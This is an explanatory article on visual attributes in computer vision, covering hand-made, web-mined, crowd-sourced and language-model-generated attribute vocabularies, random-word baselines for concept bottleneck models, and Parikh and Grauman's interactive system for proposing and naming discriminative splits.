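# Discovering visual attributes and asking people to name them

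## Visual attributes and where their names come from

In computer vision, a visual attribute is a property that images of several categories share, such as "spotted", "furry", "metallic" or "open". Maji, in *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques*, cites early work by Tamura and colleagues that described textures by their coarseness, contrast, directionality, line-likeness, regularity and roughness. From about 2009, researchers made more use of attributes in recognizing objects and scenes, as a layer between the raw measurements a program takes from an image and the category it assigns to the image.

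In 2009, most recognizers went from measurements to category in one step. *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, published that year by Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, gives the example of a system trained on horses and people and then shown a centaur. The system has no category for a centaur, so it has no sensible output. A system that recognizes attributes can at least report legs, a torso and a face.

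### From image to category

An attribute-based recognizer first turns the image into a list of numbers. Farhadi and colleagues used 9,751 numbers for each object, which were counts of colors, textures, edge directions and small local patterns, both over the whole object and within each of six grid cells. The numbers make each image a point in a feature space, here with 9,751 dimensions. A separate classifier for each attribute then takes that point as input and outputs 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if it does not (some systems keep a graded score instead). Finally, a category classifier uses these outputs to pick a category.

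*Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) defines each attribute as a function $a_j: X \to \{0,1\}$ from the feature space to a yes or no, and the category classifier as a function $h: A \to Y$ from the attribute outputs to the categories. Because $h$ receives only the attribute outputs, it cannot tell a giraffe from a leopard if both produce the same row of ones and zeros, even if they are far apart in feature space. The set of attributes the system uses, called its attribute vocabulary, therefore sets an upper limit on its accuracy.

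The attribute classifiers in this literature are mostly linear. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero:

$$a(x) = 1[w^\top x + b > 0]$$

The points where the total is exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line for two measurements, a plane for three, and the equivalent flat surface for thousands. Every binary attribute of this kind uses such a hyperplane to divide the feature space, and therefore the images, into two groups.

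Suppose a program measures only two things about a photograph, the share of green pixels ($x_1$) and the share of pixels that lie on vertical edges ($x_2$). A forest lies at (0.6, 0.3), a meadow at (0.7, 0.1) and a street at (0.1, 0.5). The rule $x_1 - x_2 - 0.1 > 0$ draws a slanting line that separates the forest and the meadow (totals of 0.2 and 0.5) from the street (−0.5). A second rule, $x_1 + x_2 - 0.85 > 0$, separates the forest (0.05) from the meadow and the street (−0.05 and −0.25). The category classifier receives 1,1 for the forest, 1,0 for the meadow and 0,0 for the street, enough to tell all three apart.

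Both splits are discriminative, meaning they help tell the task's categories apart. People would probably call the first one "natural". The second is harder to name because no ordinary word means that green and vertical edges add up to more than 0.85, although a person who saw only these three photographs might try "wooded". A split is nameable if people who see images from its two sides can say in a word or short phrase what distinguishes them. Not every split can have its own name, because a line can tilt in infinitely many ways and the number of words is limited.

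Many of these systems used a linear support vector machine (SVM) to choose among the lines that would divide the training examples. An SVM favors the line with the widest gap, or margin, between itself and the nearest examples on either side, a criterion that has nothing to do with language.

### What a name adds

The category classifier does not need names, since it works on ones and zeros. Names matter when a person has to read the system's output or provide its input.

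The simplest such use is description. Farhadi and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark 64 attributes on objects from the twenty classes of PASCAL VOC 2008, a standard image collection. They then used Yahoo's image search to collect images of twelve more classes, chosen to resemble the first twenty but combine the attributes differently. For example, they chose wolves for their similarity to dogs, and centaurs for their similarity to people and horses. Classifiers trained on the first set to recognize attributes such as "has snout" or "is furry" could then describe animals and objects in the second set, even though the system had not been trained on those classes. The same classifiers could also report what was unusual about a familiar object. The system made 752 reports that a typical attribute was missing, such as an aeroplane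 with no visible wing, and a check by hand found 68.2% of them correct. Of its 951 reports of an attribute that did not belong, 47.3% were correct, and one of the errors labelled a road bike's handlebar a "horn".

Names also allow zero-shot recognition, in which a system recognizes a category from a list of its attributes, without any training images of it. A person tells the system that a goat has four legs, a face, horns and fur. The system then predicts the attributes of a new image and assigns it to the category whose list matches them most closely. Farhadi and colleagues reached 32.5% accuracy on twelve new classes this way, compared with about 8% for guessing. A learner that compared images by their raw measurements needed eight example images per category to do as well.

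A third use is correcting the system's mistakes. Parkash and Parikh let a user explain a mistake instead of just marking it. If the system mistakes a tiger for a giraffe and the user replies that the neck is too short, the system labels every image with a neck shorter than the tiger's as "not giraffe" and retrains, so one remark yields many training examples. Biswas and Parikh (2013) built on this method. In their example, a user objects that a scene is "too open to be a forest". The system then weighs how likely each more open scene is to be a true negative example, rather than labeling them all "not forest".

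All of this depends on each classifier detecting the attribute it is named after. In the PASCAL images, almost everything with wheels is also metallic, so a classifier for "wheel" may learn to detect "metallic" instead, and the error goes unnoticed until the system is given an image of a wooden carriage. Farhadi and colleagues found that the correlation between the two attributes in the annotations was 0.71 in the PASCAL set and only 0.17 in the Yahoo set, but the classifiers' predictions on the Yahoo set still correlated at 0.56. To correct this, they chose the measurements that best separate objects of the same class with and without the attribute, such as cars with visible wheels from cars without, and trained the final classifier on those measurements alone. The correlation in the predictions fell to 0.28, and zero-shot accuracy rose from 25.2% to the 32.5% above.

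### Semantic and discriminative attributes

Farhadi and colleagues called their 64 named attributes semantic. These covered shapes ("is cylindrical"), parts ("has head") and materials ("has wood"), but they were not enough to distinguish the twenty classes. A cat and a dog, for example, can have all the same attributes from the list. Even when the researchers gave a simple statistical classifier (naive Bayes) the human annotations instead of the images, it identified the class only 74% of the time. The errors are partly due to the vocabulary, but some may be due to naive Bayes, which treats attributes as independent, and some to the annotators, who agreed with each other on 84.1% of labels.

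So they added attributes called discriminative attributes, of the form "dogs have it but sheep do not". For each one, the program randomly chose one to five classes or attributes for each side and ignored images that belonged to neither. It also chose a random subset of the measurements, such as texture alone, and trained a linear SVM to separate the two sides. After doing this tens of thousands of times, the researchers kept 1,000 splits that separated validation images well. These splits have no names, and "it" refers to whatever difference the SVM found in the chosen measurements.

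On the ordinary task of identifying the PASCAL classes, a linear SVM reached 58.5% accuracy with the raw measurements, 54.6% with only the semantic attributes, and 59.4% when the unnamed attributes were added. When the attribute classifiers used the selected measurements described above, accuracy was 56.1% with the semantic attributes and 58.3% with both kinds. The semantic attributes alone were thus two to four points less accurate than the raw measurements, and adding the unnamed ones recovered most or all of the difference. Farhadi and colleagues wrote that attributes did not significantly help in naming familiar objects.

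The difference was much larger when the system learned new categories from few images. A learner with only the semantic attributes needed almost 100 images per category to match the 32.5% achieved with the verbal descriptions, while a learner with both kinds of attributes needed three. The discriminative attributes did about as well alone as with the semantic ones.

That is early support for the view that the useful dimensions are the ones without names, but the comparison is uneven. It sets 64 named attributes from a list against 1,000 unnamed ones that the researchers had selected for how well a classifier could predict them. A thousand well-chosen named attributes might have done as well. Nobody showed the 1,000 splits to people and asked what they saw, so a split that is unnamed in the system, such as a texture split between cats and dogs, may still have a name in English.

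### Animals with Attributes

The standard example of a vocabulary that experts made by hand is in Animals with Attributes, a dataset that Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling introduced the same year in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (2009). According to the dataset's page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), it has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table that gives each kind a value on 85 attributes. The psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues had already created the table for a 1991 article in *Cognitive Science* that had nothing to do with computer vision.

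Each value is assigned to an animal rather than to a single photograph, so the annotation requires only 4,250 entries (50 animals times 85 attributes). But this also means that every picture of a swimming species is labeled "swims", even if it was taken on land. Some attributes, such as "hibernate", are hardly visual, and a classifier can learn them only from visual features that happen to occur with them in the pictures.

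Researchers mostly used the dataset for zero-shot recognition. *Zero-Shot Learning posed as a Missing Data Problem* (2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which a system trains on forty of the animals and then has to recognize the other ten. The method that Lampert and colleagues proposed, direct attribute prediction, follows the scheme above with a fixed rule in place of a trained category classifier. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write it as

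$$f(x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{c} \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

For each unseen animal $c$, the system computes a ratio for every attribute in the animal's row of the table. The numerator is the probability, according to the $m$-th attribute classifier, that image $x$ has the value listed for that attribute. The denominator is how common that value is among the training animals, so a tail counts for little if nearly every animal has one. The system multiplies the ratios and picks the animal with the highest product.

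ISTA (2017) reports that this method identified 57.1% of the images on the original division of the animals and 44.1% on a newer one. The newer division exists because researchers had begun taking their image measurements from neural networks already trained on some of the supposedly unseen animals. The best of the thirteen methods listed reached 68.3% on the newer division. Xian and colleagues criticize the two-stage design because it trains classifiers to predict attributes but is judged on categories. An attribute can be easy to predict without helping to distinguish the animals at hand.

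### Names or separation

Hand-made lists were one source of attributes among several. Others took their words from text on the web, or let an algorithm divide the feature space and did without words. Parikh and Grauman compared these sources on the poster for their 2011 paper:

| Source of the attributes | Discriminative? | Nameable? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made lists | Maybe not | Yes |
| Text from the web | Maybe not | Yes |
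| Automatic splits of the feature space | Yes | Maybe not |

Parikh and Grauman argue that a list of attributes from experts may describe the categories well and still fail, because a property that is obvious to a zoologist need not correspond to a clean division in the program's measurements. Maji adds that the more precise a vocabulary gets, the fewer people can use it. Most people can judge the shape of an airplane's nose, but only a specialist can name the alloy. An algorithm that looks for clean divisions avoids both problems, but the divisions it finds may not match anything people have a word for. Parikh and Grauman wrote that nameability and discriminativeness "appear to be at odds".

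The "maybe not" in each row is a guess about frequency, and in 2011 there was little to base it on. The first row had a relevant figure from Farhadi and colleagues' experiments, the 74% that naive Bayes achieved on human annotations. The third row had no comparable figure, because finding one means showing people many automatic splits and recording what they say. Parikh and Grauman did this as part of a system that proposes splits and asks people to name them. This let them measure how often a split that separates the categories also has a name, and how much accuracy a recognizer loses if it keeps only the splits with names.

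## Vocabularies that start from words

Experts had written attribute lists for animals and a few other subjects, but most kinds of object had no such list. Many did have text written about them, especially if they were for sale. Berg, Berg and Shih (2010) collected product photographs and the sellers' descriptions in *Automatic Attribute Discovery and Characterization from Noisy Web Data*, and used a program to identify which of the sellers' words refer to something visible. Every attribute found this way has a name from the start, but the images may not support it.

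### Attributes from shopping sites

The data came from like.com, a website that gathered listings from more than 150 online sources. There were 37,795 images: 14,765 of shoes, 9,235 of earrings, 9,145 of handbags and 4,650 of ties. The photographs were easy to work with because they showed the product without background clutter. The descriptions were harder because they mixed visual details with sales language. One description, reproduced in Martin's course slides *Attributes*, invites the reader to "rock and roll in these sexy, strapped heels", but also mentions gray patent leather, pleated satin, a one-inch platform and a five-inch cone heel.

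Berg and colleagues used almost no knowledge of language to choose candidate attributes. Their program removes punctuation and common function words, then treats every remaining string of up to four consecutive words that occurs more than 200 times as a candidate. They didn't use a dictionary because some words have different meanings on these sites than in ordinary English. A "stiletto" is a heel rather than a knife, a "hobo" is a kind of handbag rather than a homeless person, and "clutch" is another kind of handbag rather than a verb.

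The program then trains a classifier for each candidate phrase. The positive examples are images whose description contains the phrase, and the negative examples are a random sample of the rest, so nobody has to label images by hand. The classifiers are boosted rather than linear. Each one adds up the weighted outputs of many simple rules, and each rule compares a single measurement of color, texture or local shape with a threshold.

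To rank the phrases by "visualness", Berg and colleagues ran each classifier on images held back from training. They scored it by average precision, which is high when the classifier gives its highest outputs to images whose text contains the phrase. "Front platform" scored 95%, "stiletto" 91% and "running shoe" 86%. Low-scoring phrases included "supple" (46%), "pretty" (41%) and "appeal" (40%). For handbags, "beaded" and "mesh" ranked as highly visual, and "easy" and "look" as less so.

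Sellers use different words for the same thing, so the program also merges phrases. It goes down the ranking and keeps a phrase only if its classifier provides significantly more information about which descriptions contain the phrase than any classifier already kept. Otherwise it treats the phrase as a synonym. Comparing the texts alone would not work, because sellers who write "peep-toe" rarely also write "open-toe", and "peep-toe" shares a word with its opposite, "closed-toe".

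Some of the resulting groups are sensible, such as "silver" with "metallic". Another groups "stiletto" and "stiletto heel" with "sexy", "fabulous", "styling" and "traction", none of which means a thin heel. Sellers presumably like to call such shoes sexy, so a classifier can predict the word from the heel. "Traction" may be there because sellers use it only for shoes without thin heels, so a classifier that detects thin heels also helps predict when the word is absent.

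A further step decides whether an attribute belongs to one part of the product or to the whole. The text does not tell the program where in the picture to look, so it cuts each image into overlapping blocks of 70 by 70 pixels and assumes that an image has the attribute if at least one block does. If block $j$ of image $i$ shows the attribute with probability $p_{ij}$, the image has it with probability

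$$p_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_{ij})$$

where the product is the probability that every block lacks it. After training, the program adds up the block probabilities over many images and checks how much of the picture it needs to cover 95% of the total. A small share means that the attribute is local. "Stiletto" settled on the heel and "tote" on the handles, while "blue" and "paisley" spread over the whole object. For the shoe brand "asics", the classifier picked out the logo.

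The program also trains the block classifier separately on color, texture and shape measurements, and labels the attribute with the type that works best. This worked well for colors and for shapes such as "ankle strap", but less well for textures ("suede" and "snake" were labeled as shapes). "Wedding" was labeled as a color because many wedding shoes have a similar color scheme.

Berg and colleagues compared the ranking with human judgment on the ten highest and ten lowest phrases for each kind of product. For each phrase, ten workers on Mechanical Turk saw images with and without the phrase in their text, then sorted new images into the same two groups. The phrases that workers predicted most accurately counted as visual. Workers and program agreed on 70% of the phrases for shoes, 80% for earrings and for handbags, and 90% for ties, where chance would give about 50%. This agreement is decent,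 but it covers only the two ends of the ranking, where agreement should be easiest. Both the workers and the program were also predicting where a phrase occurs, so their agreement doesn't show that "wedding", for example, is a good name for a color scheme.

The experiment also did not use the phrases to tell categories apart, so it gave no reason to change the "maybe not" that Parikh and Grauman gave web text under "discriminative". Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues (2016) later returned to noisy web text in *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations*, using the activations of a deep network as their measurements.

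### What nobody writes down

A vocabulary mined from text can contain only what people wrote down. People don't write in a caption that a microwave oven is rectangular, because anyone who knows the word knows the shape. Berg and colleagues noticed a milder form of this in their own data, where the description of a black shoe will quite likely not contain "black". When some sellers leave the word out, black shoes end up among the negative examples for "black", which makes the classifier worse. A phrase that all sellers leave out never reaches the 200 occurrences needed to train a classifier. Maji adds in his survey that captioned images on the web cover most categories poorly.

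In *Discovering a Lexicon of Parts and Attributes*, Maji (2012) paid people to write the missing text. Workers saw two images of the same kind of object and listed five visible differences, each in a form like "red rudder vs. blue rudder". The images showed birds (one image of each of 200 species, in 1,600 random pairs), airplanes (200 images, 1,000 pairs) and people (400 images, 1,600 pairs). About 80–85% of the sentences followed the format.

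The format makes the sentences easy to analyze. A word that appears on both sides, such as "rudder", is probably a part, and words that replace each other, such as "red" and "blue", are probably values of the same property. Maji adapted a word-alignment model from machine translation to match the left side with the right. Such models normally match the words of a French sentence with those of an English one. The adapted model links parts to properties, showing for example that people distinguish rudders by color and wheels by number. It needs no grammar or list of colors. It makes mistakes with phrases, such as splitting "one front wheel" into a statement about fronts and a statement about wheels.

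Random pairs favor attributes that divide the images evenly. If a fraction $p$ of the images has an attribute, a pair can reveal it only if one image has it and the other does not, which happens with probability

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The chance that two randomly chosen images differ in an attribute is one half if half the images have it, and about one in fifty if 1% do. Workers mention the attribute less often than that, since they also have to notice the difference and choose it as one of the five. How often they mention an attribute is therefore a rough measure of how well it separates the images.

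For birds, the most frequent difference was beak size, followed by tail length. Workers also compared the birds to familiar ones such as sparrows, ducks and crows. For airplanes, the most frequent difference was rudder color, which varies by airline. The direction the airplane faced also ranked high because it divides the photographs roughly in half, but it doesn't help recognize a type of airplane. The procedure recovered six of the twelve body parts chosen for the bird dataset. The parts it missed include the crown and the nape, which non-experts seldom name.

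Showing workers pairs of images answers the objection only for properties that vary. Hardly anyone would write under a picture of a bird that its beak is small, but the remark is natural when the bird is next to one with a large beak. If every image has the property, $p$ is 1 and the formula gives zero, so workers comparing microwave ovens would not write "rectangular", however many pairs they saw. The word isn't needed to tell microwave ovens apart, but it would help to tell them from kettles. To get it, workers would have to see an oven next to a kettle, and Maji paired only objects of the same kind.

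The experiment also left out the classifiers, so it did not test whether a program could recognize the attributes. Maji wanted attributes that do not depend on any particular set of measurements. The lexicon therefore consists of differences that people can see and name, but a program may be unable to detect some of them.

### Lists written by language models

When asked, a language model will list obvious visual features that few captions would mention. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, for the useful visual features that distinguish each category in a photo. The phrases for vehicles and animals include "four wheels" and "two wings and two legs".

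This approach does not need a separately trained classifier for each phrase either. An image-text model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large number of captioned images, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers $V$ and another that turns a phrase into a list of the same length, $T_i$. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions if the text fits the image. The score of an image on phrase $i$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

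$$s_i = \cos(V, T_i)$$

A linear classifier picks a category from the scores on all the phrases. Researchers call such systems concept bottleneck models because all the information about the image has to pass through the named attributes. However, the scores are graded, so each one can carry much more information than a one or a zero.

The lists can become very long. LaBo, an earlier system that Yan and colleagues compared against, uses 50 phrases per category by default, or 10,000 for the 200 species in CUB, the standard bird dataset. Lists of this size had performed about as well as a classifier that works directly on the image features.

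### Random words

Yan and colleagues then replaced the phrases with nonsense attributes, each made of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. CLIP scored the images on these as before, and a linear classifier learned to pick the category from the scores. The table gives the accuracy in percent. The long lists have 512 phrases, except for flowers, food and pets, where they are as long as the full list from GPT-3.

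| Dataset | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 phrases | Long random list | Long GPT-3 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 2.4 | 13.0 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Objects and animals, 10 categories | 31.3 | 60.3 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| Objects and animals, 100 categories | 10.2 | 16.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Flowers | 3.3 | 28.9 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Food | 7.8 | 16.2 | 82.7 | 82.5 |
| Pets | 14.3 | 28.1 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| Cars | 5.1 | 13.4 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
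| Animals from ImageNet | 3.8 | 8.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

With four phrases, GPT-3's phrases did much better than the nonsense on every dataset. With the long lists, GPT-3's phrases were almost three points ahead on birds and more than two on pets. On the other six datasets the difference was less than one point, with the nonsense slightly ahead on food.

The likely reason is that each score measures how far an image lies in a certain direction, and enough scores in different directions fix its position completely. The street photograph from earlier had a green share of 0.1 and a vertical-edge share of 0.5. Someone who knows only their sum, 0.6, and their difference, −0.4, can work out both numbers, whatever the sum and difference are called.

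The version of CLIP in these experiments represents each image as a vector $V$ of 512 numbers. If the image and phrase vectors all have length one, the image's scores are $s = TV$, where each row of the matrix $T$ is the vector for one phrase. With 512 phrases whose vectors are linearly independent, $T$ has an inverse and $V = T^{-1}s$. A category classifier with weights $WT^{-1}$ on the scores then gives the same outputs as one with weights $W$ on the image features, whatever the phrases mean.

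Yan and colleagues conjecture that random phrases suit this purpose because they point almost at right angles to one another in CLIP's space. They also tried phrases made of one to three random colors and the word "wings", which are meaningful for birds but point in similar directions. These did worse than random phrases when the list was long and better when it was short. Halving the random list to 256 phrases lowered accuracy only slightly, but cutting it to 64 lowered accuracy sharply.

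A dimension can thus be useful for reasons unrelated to its label, which is the phrase that somebody typed in. The random-word experiment did not test whether people could also name the dimension.

Real vocabularies include phrases for things nobody could see in a photograph. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) collects examples from three published lists for birds, and every example had passed the systems' own filters. They include "a loud, harsh cry", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and a remark about the painter Grandma Moses. An image-text model still scores any photograph against these phrases, and the category classifier can use the scores.

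### How short the list can be

Yan and colleagues concluded that most of a long list is redundant, and looked for a small subset that would work as well. Because there are too many combinations to try them all, their program first learns a fixed number of directions that separate the categories, with a penalty that keeps the directions near the region of CLIP's space where the phrases lie. It then replaces each direction with the closest unused phrase from GPT-3's list, and trains a new category classifier on those phrases alone.

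On the 200 bird species, 8 selected phrases gave 31.7% accuracy, 16 gave 48.6% and 32 gave 60.3%, compared with 67.6% for 512. A random choice of 32 phrases from the same list gave 40.6%. A linear classifier using all 312 attributes that people had marked in the dataset's images reached 47.4%, slightly less than the 16 selected phrases. Noisy annotation is part of the reason, since human-designed attributes reached 52.6% when CLIP scored the images on them instead.

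The content of the phrases matters in lists this short. With eight phrases, accuracy fell to 19.6% when the researchers asked GPT-3 for useless features instead of useful ones, and to below 6% when they asked for random features.

A phrase can still be only loosely connected to its use. One of the 32 phrases selected for birds describes the head, beak and neck ring of male mallards, and another describes a tail "shorter than other pelican species". Both are used to tell apart 200 species, very few of which are mallards or pelicans. The program chose the phrases as the nearest available words for directions it had already found, which partly explains the mismatch. A list that GPT-3 wrote for the categories of ImageNet, a general image collection that includes some birds, also worked as well for the bird species (60.4% with 32 phrases) as the list written for them.

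People saw little difference between selected and unselected phrases. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the four phrases selected for the ten-category dataset or random sets of four from the same GPT-3 list would be more useful for classifying the images. They preferred the selected phrases in 31.6% of the votes and the random sets in 19.0%, and called it a tie in 49.4%.

### Repetitions and disputes since 2025

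In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-word comparison on the same birds and controlled how many attributes each decision used. They measured this as the average number of attributes needed to account for 95% of the contributions to a decision. Their nonsense attributes were phrases like "bird pizza", which began with "bird" so that the automatic annotator would find at least a few matching images.

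One system they tested, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to mark which images show each phrase and trains attribute classifiers on those marks. By default, it looks for a phrase only in images of the categories to which the language model assigned it. In this setting, nonsense phrases came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy (76.7%) with only one or two attributes per decision. Limiting the number of attributes does not prevent this, because an attribute that is positive only for one species is practically a label for that species.

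When De Santis and colleagues had the detector check every phrase on every image, accuracy fell for both real and random phrases, though the real ones did slightly better when each decision used few attributes. Their system, which takes attributes from a trained network and then names them, did better than random words at three to five attributes per decision, but no better at ten or more. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Srivastava and colleagues in which an untrained attribute layer with random weights recovered the full accuracy once it had about as many outputs as the network had features. This fits the geometric explanation, since the experiment involved no words.

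Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, dispute that accuracy is the right test. For each image, they found the nearest neighbors by phrase scores and counted how many were also nearest neighbors according to DINOv2, an image network trained without text. Random descriptors had comparable accuracy to the lists from language models but a much lower overlap. These findings are compatible because a trained classifier can recombine the scores to extract the useful information, while the neighbor count uses the scores unchanged. In the accuracy test, the random descriptors also included the category name, which Lin and colleagues removed before measuring the overlap. Their accuracy figure is therefore weaker evidence about random words than the one from Yan and colleagues.

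There is also some evidence that a list does not have to be written for the task. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that general, predefined lists beat lists from language models by 2.3 to 2.9 points on each of four image networks. If the general lists were also longer, their length could explain part of the gain.

Researchers still generate lists in much the same way. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes getting about 26 phrases per category from a GPT-3.5 model for a dataset of 100 categories, then keeping about 17 after removing long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to a category name. These filters compare text only with text, so they cannot catch a phrase that sounds right but matches something else in the images. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses random phrases as a baseline, which shows how much accuracy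 the meaning of the words adds. Even with such a baseline, De Santis and colleagues write, there is no systematic way to check whether a system has learned the intended concept or only something that tends to occur with it.

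## The 2011 interactive system for proposing and naming splits

Parikh and Grauman's system first finds splits that the program can detect and that separate the categories, and then a person says which of them have names. Vocabularies that start from words, by contrast, may contain attributes a program cannot detect. The system takes a set of images labeled by category and produces a set of attribute classifiers, each with a name that the person typed in. The person does not have to be an expert.

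To save the time of the person naming splits, Parikh and Grauman's system proposes splits that separate the categories it currently confuses, and skips those that a statistical model predicts will have no name. The simplest alternative would be to show the person every discriminative split and keep the ones that get a name. *Interactive Discovery of Task-Specific Nameable Attributes*, a short paper that extends the system to faces, calls this impractical because many splits don't correspond to anything people can see and briefly describe.

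The main experiments used photographs of eight kinds of outdoor scene and eight kinds of animal. The program computed two descriptions of each image: Gist, a list of 512 numbers that summarizes how strongly edges of different directions and sizes occur in each region, and a color histogram with 45 numbers. Linear discriminant analysis then reduced each list to seven numbers, so each image was a point in a seven-dimensional Gist space and another in a seven-dimensional color space. This method finds directions in which the categories lie far apart compared with the spread inside each category, and eight categories allow at most seven such directions. For the faces, the program measured separate horizontal blocks so that a split could concern one part of the face.

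In principle, three binary attributes are enough to tell eight categories apart, because they have eight combinations. Real splits put some images on the wrong side, so the system needs more attributes, which it collects one at a time.

### Finding the categories that the vocabulary confuses

The program begins each round by testing the current vocabulary. It computes the attributes of every training image, and the category classifier (a linear SVM) predicts the image's category from those attributes. The program counts the results in a confusion matrix, with a row for each true category and a column for each predicted one.

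An invented example with four categories shows how this works. It uses the two measurements from the earlier example, the share of green pixels ($x_1$) and the share of pixels on vertical edges ($x_2$). A typical forest lies at (0.6, 0.3), a meadow at (0.7, 0.1), a street at (0.1, 0.5) and a tall building at (0.05, 0.8), and there are 100 training images of each. So far the vocabulary contains only "natural", which is 1 for 95 forests, 90 meadows, 20 streets with many trees and 5 tall buildings. With one bit as its input, the category classifier can give only two different answers. It gets the most images right by answering "forest" for a 1 and "tall building" for a 0:

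| True category | Predicted forest | Predicted meadow | Predicted street | Predicted tall building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Meadow | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Street | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Tall building | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The classifier is right about 190 of the 400 images, or 47.5%.

The program treats this matrix as a graph in which each category is a point and the weight of the line between two categories shows how often the classifier confuses them. The matrix has two numbers for each pair, such as one for mistaking meadows for forests and one for mistaking forests for meadows, but the next step needs a single weight. Parikh and Grauman do not say how they combined the two numbers. If the program averages them, the weight is (90 + 0)/2 = 45 for forest and meadow, 40 for street and tall building, 10 for forest and street, 5 for forest and tall building, 5 for meadow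 and tall building, and 0 for meadow and street.

The program then divides the graph into groups of categories that it often confuses with one another. It uses normalized cuts, a method that Shi and Malik, in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, developed for dividing a picture into regions. For two groups $A$ and $B$ that together make up all the categories $V$, the method minimizes

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{assoc}(A,V)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{assoc}(B,V)}$$

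Here $\mathrm{cut}(A,B)$ is the total weight of the lines between the groups, and $\mathrm{assoc}(A,V)$ adds up the weights of all lines from each category in $A$, so a line inside $A$ counts twice. If forest and meadow form one group and street and tall building the other, the lines between them weigh 20, and the value is 20/110 + 20/100, or about 0.38. The next best division has a value of 1.31.

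Without the denominators, the method would tend to split off single categories. If the classifier hardly ever confused giraffes with anything, the cut with the lowest total weight would put giraffes in a group of their own, and a group of one category has no confusion to resolve. The denominators give such a cut a high value, because splitting off a single category cuts all of its lines, which makes the first fraction 1 however light the lines are.

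Finding the exact minimum takes too long for large graphs, such as a picture with thousands of pixels. Shi and Malik therefore approximate it by solving

$$(D - W)\,y = \lambda D\,y$$

where $W$ contains the weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total weight at each point. The solution with the second-smallest $\lambda$ gives every point a number, and a cutoff on these numbers divides the points into two groups. With only eight categories, a program could also check all 127 ways of forming two groups.

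The system can cut the graph into more than two groups, and it works through them in order of average confusion, highest first. In the example, it starts with forest and meadow (45) and turns to street and tall building (40) only if the first group does not yield a named attribute. If there is no vocabulary in the first round, there is no confusion matrix, so the system works on all categories at once.

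### From a group of categories to a candidate split

The category labels don't determine which categories in a group should be on the same side of a split. If the group contains giraffes, leopards and sheep, any one of the three could be separated from the other two. The program chooses the split with max-margin clustering, which ignores the labels and looks for two clusters of images with a wide gap between them.

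Parikh and Grauman used the version by Zhang, Tsang and Kwok (2007), in *Maximum Margin Clustering Made Practical*. An ordinary SVM receives a side $y_i$, either +1 or −1, for each image $x_i$. Max-margin clustering has to find the sides as well as the hyperplane:

$$\min_{y}\ \min_{w,b,\xi}\ \|w\|^2 + 2C\sum_i \xi_i$$

subject to

$$y_i(w^\top x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0, \qquad -\ell \le \sum_i y_i \le \ell$$

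A small $\|w\|$ means a wide margin. The number $\xi_i$ is how far image $i$ falls short of the margin on its own side, and $C$ sets the penalty for that. The last condition limits how unequal the two clusters can be. Without it, the program could put every image on the same side and get an infinitely wide margin.

An obvious method is to guess the sides with a simple clustering program, train an SVM on them, move each image to the side where the SVM places it, and repeat. Zhang and colleagues found that this hardly improves on the first guess. When they tried to separate handwritten 3s from 9s, the error barely changed from the initial clustering's 19.46%. An SVM pushes images well past the margin, where switching an image's label would incur a large penalty. If $w^\top x + b$ is 3 for an image on the positive side, its penalty is 0, but switching its label would raise the penalty to 4.

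Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the SVM inside the loop with a regression that penalizes the distance $|w^\top x_i + b - y_i|$. An image at 3 now has a penalty of 2 for lying too far out. The images tend to gather near +1 and −1, where switching one to the other cluster adds only about 2 to the penalty, so the program can correct a bad first guess more easily. After each regression, it shifts $b$ to keep the clusters within the permitted sizes. The procedure usually takes about ten repetitions.

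The resulting clusters may cut through a category. Suppose that, for the 200 images of forests and meadows, one cluster contains 88 forests and 12 meadows and the other contains 12 forests and 88 meadows. Parikh and Grauman "purify" the clusters by moving every image to the one that has most of its category, so that all forests end up in the first and all meadows in the second. They then train an ordinary linear SVM on the purified clusters. In the example, it returns

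$$-4x_1 + 8x_2 + 1 > 0$$

which gives +1 for the typical forest and −1 for the typical meadow. This hyperplane is the candidate attribute.

With two categories, the clustering makes little difference because each category usually gets its own side. In larger groups, it determines which categories share a value of the attribute. It uses only the gap in the measurements, so it does not favor groupings that people would make.

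Purification applies only to the categories in the group. The program later computes the candidate for every training image, and the hyperplane may split any other category. Some cows may be "spotted" and others not, which a table with one value per animal category, like the one in Animals with Attributes, cannot represent. The SVM also allows errors, so a few forest images may still end up on the meadow side.

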